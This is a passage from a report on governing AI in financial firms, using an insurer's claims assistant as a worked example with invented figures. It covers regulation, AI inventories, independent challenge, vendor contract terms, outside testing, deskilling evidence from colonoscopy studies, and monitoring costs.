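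The insurer can do this without a new category by filing each event where it belongs, such as under claims handling or external fraud, and flagging that AI was involved, with the provider and version. Deloitte describe a similar AI flag in the ORX taxonomy as practical guidance. *Risk Taxonomy as Governance Infrastructure* (2026) also supports this approach, arguing that a taxonomy is valuable only if people can trace how the firm defined, applied and changed its categories, because weaknesses in risk management may become visible only much later. This approach keeps responsibility with the head of claims and lets the risk department find every loss from one version of the model. It fails when staff do not know that AI was involved, for instance because a supplier added it to an existing product.

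### Rules in the EU, Singapore, the UK and Canada

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on deployers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that score individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, but not systems that handle claims for stolen bicycles. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

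A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination can qualify even without an outage. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them under financial law, which makes the EU's binding rules more like the OCC's approach than they first appear. In 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk duties from August of that year to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

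Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025. They would have firms keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The OCC, by contrast, gives technical sophistication little weight. Firms would have twelve months to adapt once the Singapore guidelines became final.

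Canada's federal financial supervisor, OSFI, explicitly includes AI methods in the definition of a model in Guideline E-23, which it published in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. US agencies, by contrast, excluded generative AI from SR 26-2 in April 2026.

The United Kingdom relies on general rules. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI, because its existing rules already require firms to avoid foreseeable harm to customers and make senior managers personally accountable. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach and asked the regulator for practical guidance by the end of the year. The existing rules are clearer for insurers than this criticism might suggest. A British insurer must handle claims promptly and fairly and must not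 unreasonably reject them. These obligations apply equally whether a human handler or an AI assistant misread the clause.

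## What people, authority and access does a firm need?

A firm can rent an AI model, buy monitoring software and hire outsiders to attack its systems, but it still needs its own people to decide what counts as a good output, judge test results and switch a system off. Those people also need information that only the provider has. The insurer's figures are again invented.

### Work that has to stay inside the firm

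Only the insurer can keep a full list of where it uses AI, because each supplier knows only its own products. The insurer also has to define a good answer itself. For example, how it treats customers who miss the deadline for reporting damage determines whether an answer about burst pipes can leave that deadline out.

The insurer should own its reference cases as well. If the provider held the 400 questions and their agreed answers, its engineers could adjust the assistant until it passed, and the insurer would lose the cases when it changed provider.

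A firm can hire outsiders to run tests, but it needs someone on staff who can tell when their conclusions are wrong. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which describes a testing project in Singapore, includes a guest article by a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI. He writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 test prompts for each type of risk. But 10,000 independent prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure even once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. An insurer with no one able to check his figure would buy about a ninth of the tests needed for that confidence.

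The insurer also needs its own way to stop a system, because a manager can't do so by emailing the provider's help desk on a Saturday. If every request to the assistant passes through the insurer's own software, staff can cut it off there. One named person on each shift needs the technical access and permission to use it without asking first. If her manager blames her for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, she will wait until she is certain next time, and a serious fault in claims can cost £95,000 a week.

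### An inventory of AI uses

The OCC's framework for bank examiners describes an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fallback arrangements, according to Mayer Brown. The insurer should add the model version, the data the system can read, the date of the last test and the person who can stop the system. The customer chat and the claims recommendations run on the same model but need separate entries because they have different owners and can do different kinds of harm. If a department wants to use a tool for something new, such as showing customers text that only staff have seen, the owner should update the entry and have the tool reviewed again.

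Staff use some AI tools without going through the purchasing department. A handler who is behind with her files might paste a medical report into a free chatbot on her phone. The insurer can look for such uses by asking staff, with a promise not to punish honest answers, and by checking expense claims and network records for AI services. It should also offer an approved tool for the same job, because a ban alone would probably push more of it onto private phones.

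Other uses of AI arrive in software the insurer already has. National Law Review (2026) advises banks to include AI functions built into suppliers' products when they compile their inventories. Suppose the insurer's document software gains a button that summarises a claim file. Nobody ordered or tested it, but handlers start reading the summary instead of the file when they review the assistant's recommendations. If the button runs on the same model as the assistant, handlers are checking that model's recommendations against its own summary. The insurer can ask each supplier at every contract renewal which AI functions it has added, and keep new ones switched off until somebody has agreed to take responsibility for them.

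A firm can roughly estimate how many uses of AI it has missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose an insurer's staff survey finds 30 uses and a search of its network and payment records finds 24, with 18 appearing in both. The survey found three-quarters of the uses in the records (18 of 24), so it probably found about three-quarters of all uses, which puts the total at about 40 (30 / 0.75). The insurer has found 36, so about four are still missing. This method assumes that the searches are independent, and the true total is probably higher because both can miss uses such as a chatbot on a private phone.

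### Dividing the work, and the independence problem

The table divides the main tasks between the insurer's three lines.

| Task | Business | Risk department | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Reports each use and names an owner | Keeps the list and searches for missing uses | Searches one department itself and compares |
| Definition of a good output | Writes the criteria | Questions them, and the costs put on each error | Checks that graders apply them |
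| Reference cases | Agrees the answers and updates them | Holds back some cases from the developers | Traces a sample of answers to the policies |
| Test results | Runs the routine tests | Tests fresh cases and can block a release | Checks that decisions followed the results |
| Stopping a system | Can stop it at any time | Can order a stop | Watches a practice stop |

This division fails if the only people who understand the assistant are those who built or chose it. The manager who persuaded the board to buy it has a reason to want it to succeed. A risk analyst who has never used such a system has no such stake, but she may not know enough to challenge the developers' report. US bank supervisors wanted challengers to be both competent and independent, and a firm new to AI may have nobody who is both.

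The insurer can avoid much of this problem because checking an answer takes different knowledge from building the system that wrote it. Suppose the developers report that a new version answers 97% of questions correctly. The analyst can test that claim without knowing how a language model works. She draws 100 recent questions herself, runs them through the new version, and has experienced staff from another team grade the answers, which takes about five hours. If the developers are right, she should see about three wrong answers, and the chance of seeing nine or more is only about 0.3%. Nine or more would therefore give her good grounds to block the release.

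Some checks require technical knowledge, such as testing whether the assistant's account can open files it should not have access to. The insurer can train one person in the risk department to make these checks, borrow an engineer who worked on a different system, or pay an outsider. The developers should answer the reviewer's questions but should not choose the test cases or edit her report.

### The skills, and how many firms have them

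Subject experts do most of the work. They write the criteria, grade outputs and settle disputed cases. A statistician designs the samples and works out whether a change in the results is larger than chance would explain, which might take a few days a month. A security tester attacks the system before each major change. An engineer keeps the logs and maintains the mechanism for stopping the system. An auditor must be able to follow one decision from the customer's file through the log to the payment. In a small firm, one person can do two of these jobs, as long as nobody picks the cases that test their own work.

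The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) adds that testers need to be able to produce realistic test data, which it says is harder than it looks, and to know the law that applies to the system. For example, a tester of hiring software has to know the rules on fair treatment of applicants.

Survey findings suggest that many financial firms lack some of this knowledge. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), based on a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% already used AI. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* reports that 46% of respondents only partially understood the AI they used, and that the problem was worse with systems from outside suppliers. Such systems made up a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022,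 according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

The 46% is hard to interpret because firms rated themselves. Nobody fully understands how a large language model reaches an answer, so a firm that admits to partial understanding may know more than one that claims full understanding. The figures are also two years old. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the Bank and the FCA ran a new survey in 2026, with results due by the end of the year.

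The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers a larger and more recent survey of 628 organisations, including 203 financial technology companies, 149 established financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators. Berchem, in *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that half of the financial firms used methods for explaining their models' outputs, while the other half did not or were unsure. Vendors rated more than half of their financial clients as having little or no expertise in such methods. Vendors have a reason to underrate their clients' expertise because they sell it themselves, but the firms' own answers are consistent with these ratings.

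The Cambridge survey also describes a shortage of skilled people as a critical barrier to using AI in finance, and NIST's workshop participants had trouble hiring. The insurer may find it easier to teach statistics and testing to a few good claims handlers than to recruit AI specialists and teach them insurance. It would still have to buy some of the security testing.

### What to obtain from providers

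The insurer should try to get seven things from each provider. The last column shows what the insurer can do itself if the provider refuses.

| From the provider | What the insurer uses it for | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Testing before customers see new behaviour | Run the reference set every night |
| Fixed versions | Keeping the model the same between tests | Run an open model on its own machines |
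| Logs | Finding out which version gave a wrong answer | Record every request and reply in its own software |
| Test results, with the method | Deciding what else to test | Assume nothing and test more |
| Permission to test | Attacking a copy without losing its account | Test only its own filters and permissions |
| Incident reports | Searching for affected customers | Watch the provider's status page and its own fault rate |
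| A way out | Moving to another provider without a gap in service | Keep instructions, documents and cases in a portable form |

These substitutes are weaker than the contract rights. A nightly test can reveal a change only after it has reached customers, and the insurer's own log will not show which server handled a request.

National Law Review suggests putting such terms in an AI addendum to an existing contract. The addendum would also limit the use of customer data to train models, name any AI companies the supplier relies on, require cooperation with investigations, grant audit rights and divide liability clearly. A small software company may be reselling access to a large provider's model, so without those names the insurer might not know that two of its suppliers depend on the same model.

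If the provider operates an agent for the insurer, the contract should also specify what the agent may do. In Mayer Brown's example, a customer-service agent may answer account questions and book appointments, but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for a claim. The law firm suggests precise, testable limits, including the point at which the agent must stop and ask a person. For higher-risk uses, it says the contract may limit the buyer's remedies to serious breaches while still requiring the provider to report actions outside the agent's authority. This is the law firm's advice, not an OCC requirement, but the reports would give the insurer the near misses it needs for its records.

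A small insurer can rarely negotiate its contract with a large provider, which has little reason to change its standard terms for one customer. The insurer can still compare providers' standard terms before choosing one, since some offer fixed model versions to every customer. It can also join other small insurers in asking for better terms and share the cost of a set of test attacks with them, though each insurer still needs its own reference answers.

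A small buyer can also limit what it uses the system for. If the provider gives no notice of changes and the insurer can't test often, the insurer can use the assistant only to find the relevant clause and leave the decision to refuse a claim entirely to a human handler. This loses some of the savings, but makes an unannounced change less likely to lead the insurer to refuse a valid claim.

### Outside testers and Singapore's pilot

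The insurer's own testers know its policies, can read its customers' files and can test every week. They may also overlook the same problems as their colleagues, and their manager may be responsible for the system they are testing. Outside testers have seen other firms' failures and usually know more attacks. They are less independent than they look if they hope for another contract, so the risk department should hire them and receive their report directly.

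The best-documented trial of outside testing is Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications. Participants included banks, a hospital and an airport. Each application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and the testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model behind it.

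In many cases the two sides together spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours. Deciding what to test took so much of this time that little remained for running the tests, and most testers used only a few hundred cases. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or producing suitable test data. Four reported difficulty getting time with subject experts, and AI Verify Foundation concluded that organisations underestimate how much work these experts need to do for testing. The insurer should therefore expect its own staff to spend time on testing even when it pays outsiders.

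An application at Changi General Hospital shows why the experts matter. It summarises medical reports and recommends when a patient should return for a check. A standard measure of summary quality may weight every fact equally, but a doctor knows that a wrong number of polyps (growths in the bowel) can make the whole summary useless. A claims expert would say the same about a wrong date of loss.

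The hospital's testers, from the firm Softserve, first compared the application's final output with an expert's answer. They then also checked whether it had extracted the right facts from the reports and whether its recommendation matched the medical guideline for those facts. The insurer could split its claims test the same way. If the assistant reads the date correctly but applies the wrong deadline, the fault is in how it uses the policy, so improving how it reads documents will not help.

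The pilot is weak evidence that outside testing makes systems safer. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so they can't say how many faults the testers found or whether anyone fixed them. They also had no comparison group that tested in-house.

Singapore has since turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). In May 2026 it announced a scheme to accredit testing firms (Singapore Economic Development Board, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation lasts 12 months and covers a firm's competence within a stated scope. It does not certify that any AI system is safe, and the buyer is still responsible for accepting the remaining risks. Accreditation could help an insurer choose a tester, but an accredited firm's report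 still goes out of date when the provider changes the model.

### When staff stop doing the work

Every fallback in the insurer's plan depends on people still being able to decide claims without the assistant. They may get worse at deciding claims if they rarely do so. Respondents to the Cambridge survey worried about "collective forgetting", in which staff no longer know how to take over in a crisis.

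The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks. In a study published in August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had begun to use it. They compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after.

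*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If a similar fall occurred at the insurer, handlers would miss things in claim files that they used to catch.

The study does not prove that the software caused the decline. It did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so changes in the patients, the season or the choice of which examinations to do without AI could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

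A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

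| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it.

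Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people work unaided again. That recovery would be of little help to the insurer in an emergency, because handlers who suddenly lost the assistant would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

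Looking for growths on a screen is also very different from reading an insurance policy, so the insurer can't use either study to predict how much skill its handlers would lose. It can limit this loss with little extra work by having each handler decide a random tenth of their claims, about three a month, without the assistant. New staff should do more, because the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did better with the software but showed no clear lasting benefit from it.

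The insurer should not wait for proof of a decline. If experts re-decided 50 of these unassisted claims each month, detecting a rise in the handlers' error rate from 8% to 12% would take about 18 months of results from each of the two periods being compared.

### What it costs

The table estimates the staff time the insurer needs for monitoring. It leaves out the handlers' ordinary review of recommendations, which takes about 100 hours a month.

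| Work | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Grading 600 answers a week, at three minutes each | 130 |
| Grading 100 of those answers a second time | 22 |
| Blind re-decision of 100 claims, at half an hour each | 50 |
| Extra time to decide 100 claims without the assistant | 40 |
| Planted errors | 5 |
| Updating and running the reference set | 10 |
| Inventory, suppliers' notices and practice stops | 15 |
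| Statistics and reports | 15 |
| Total | 287 |

The work takes about two full-time people, who cost about £138,000 a year at £40 an hour. 100 hours of outside testing at £150 an hour would add £15,000.

Grading the customer answers takes 152 hours a month, a small fraction of the time the assistant saves, since staff would need about 670 hours a day to answer all the questions themselves. The claims work takes a larger share of the time saved. If a handler needs half an hour to decide a claim unaided and six minutes to review a recommendation, the assistant saves 400 hours a month on 1,000 claims, and the claims work in the table takes 95 of those hours.

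The assistant would save only 40 hours a month for a smaller insurer with 100 monthly claims. That insurer would need almost as many graded claims as a larger one to detect a given change in the error rate, because the required sample depends on the size of the change and hardly on the number of customers. Re-deciding 100 claims would take 50 hours, more than the assistant saves, so such a firm might do better to keep deciding claims itself.

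Within a fixed budget, the insurer should grade most where faults do most harm. Statisticians have a rule for dividing a sample between groups, and the insurer can adapt it by adding the cost of a fault:

share of the sample ∝ N × L × √(p(1 − p))

Here N is the number of answers in the group, L is the average loss from a faulty answer and p is the fault rate. Suppose a faulty answer about whether a policy covers a particular loss costs £50 on average, including the harm to the customer, and any other faulty answer costs £2. Each day the assistant gives 1,000 answers about cover, with a fault rate of 10%, and 9,000 others, with a fault rate of 3.3%. The formula gives 15,000 for the first group and about 3,200 for the second, so about 490 of the 600 graded answers should be about cover.

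That division gives the most precise estimate of the total loss, but it widens the margin of error for the overall fault rate to about ±3 percentage points, from ±1.6 for a purely random sample of 600. The insurer's 5% warning limit would then be hard to use. Grading 400 answers about cover and 200 others is a reasonable compromise, with a margin of about ±2.3 points.

The same reasoning applies across the inventory, and a firm can use the OCC's tiers to sort the entries. A tool that drafts notes of internal meetings may need only an owner and a way for staff to report mistakes. If the assistant recommends refusing a claim for a house fire, an experienced handler should read the whole file every time, because the insurer receives few such claims and a wrong refusal could ruin a family.
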